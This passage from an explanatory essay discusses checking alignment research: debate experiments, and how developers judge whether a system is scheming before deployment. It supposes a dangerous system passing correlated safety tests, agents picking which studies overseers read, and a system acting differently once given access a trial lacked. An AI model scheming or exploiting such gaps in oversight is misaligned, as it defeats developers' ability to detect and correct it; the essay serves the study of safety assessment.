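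The claim about debate can also be tested by experiment. Researchers choose questions with known answers, tell one AI system to defend the right answer and another to defend a wrong one, and see which answer an uninformed judge accepts. Carlsmith suggests similar experiments, such as hiding mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether AI assistance helps people find them, or removing recent physics results from a model's training data to see whether non-specialists can recover them with the model's help. If agents can run many such experiments, research that is easy to check could make conceptual research easier to check too.

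A task may also look impossible to check only because current attempts are so poor. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year period. The earliest attempts were too far from correct for a test to grade, but later models' attempts showed that the task could be graded. This is encouraging, but the task was to reproduce existing research, so the results could be compared with that research.

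The optimists are right that experiments can settle much more of alignment research than its theoretical beginnings might suggest. People still disagree about how much an experiment shows about the original claim. If honest debaters win on school-level science questions, someone still has to judge whether they would win on questions that no human understands. Similarly, Bowkis and colleagues describe a judge who has to decide how relevant an experiment on one specially trained model is to the safety of another. Experiments make that judgement better informed, but it is still conceptual. An experiment that becomes possible in five years also can't help with a decision this year.

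### Judging that a system is safe to deploy

Before releasing a new AI system, a developer has to judge whether the evidence shows that it is safe enough. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgment an "overall safety assessment", by which they mean an estimate of the probability that the system isn't scheming. The assessment relies on other research, including evaluations, interpretability results and conceptual arguments, so an undetected error in any of these can affect it.

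An overall conclusion can also be wrong when every study behind it is right. If a dangerous system would pass each of ten independent safety tests half the time, it would pass all ten about once in a thousand times, so ten passes are very reassuring. But the tests may all rely on one assumption about how the system behaves. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and the dangerous system would pass every test if it were, the chance of ten passes rises about a hundredfold, to about 10%. Agents that share a model and training data may produce many studies with the same assumptions, which become harder to notice as the number of studies grows.

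If an agent picked out the few most important studies, the developer would have less to read but would have to trust the agent's choice. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods for supervising AI systems, such as debate, don't solve the problem either. These methods help people judge separate parts of an argument but don't provide a good way to combine uncertain conclusions that may all be wrong for the same reason.

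Mistakes in most research are easier to recover from than mistakes in alignment research. Carlsmith notes that a developer can try again if a flawed idea ruins a training run, whereas a flawed safety assessment may lead to irreversible harm. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that AI developers can ultimately measure their systems' capabilities by objective results such as revenue, but have to rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment.

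This task can't be checked adequately with little effort. At a minimum, independent experts would need to see the original results as well as the summary, and ask how the conclusion would change if each major assumption were false. In the example of the ten tests, finding the shared assumption would be more useful than running an eleventh test that also relied on it.

A developer can make the judgement easier by narrowing it. Letting 500 people use a system for a month without internet access requires less evidence than releasing it to everyone, because an error would probably do less damage and someone might notice it sooner. But a limited trial can't show how the system would behave with access and opportunities it didn't have in the trial, which is where a mistake could do the most harm.
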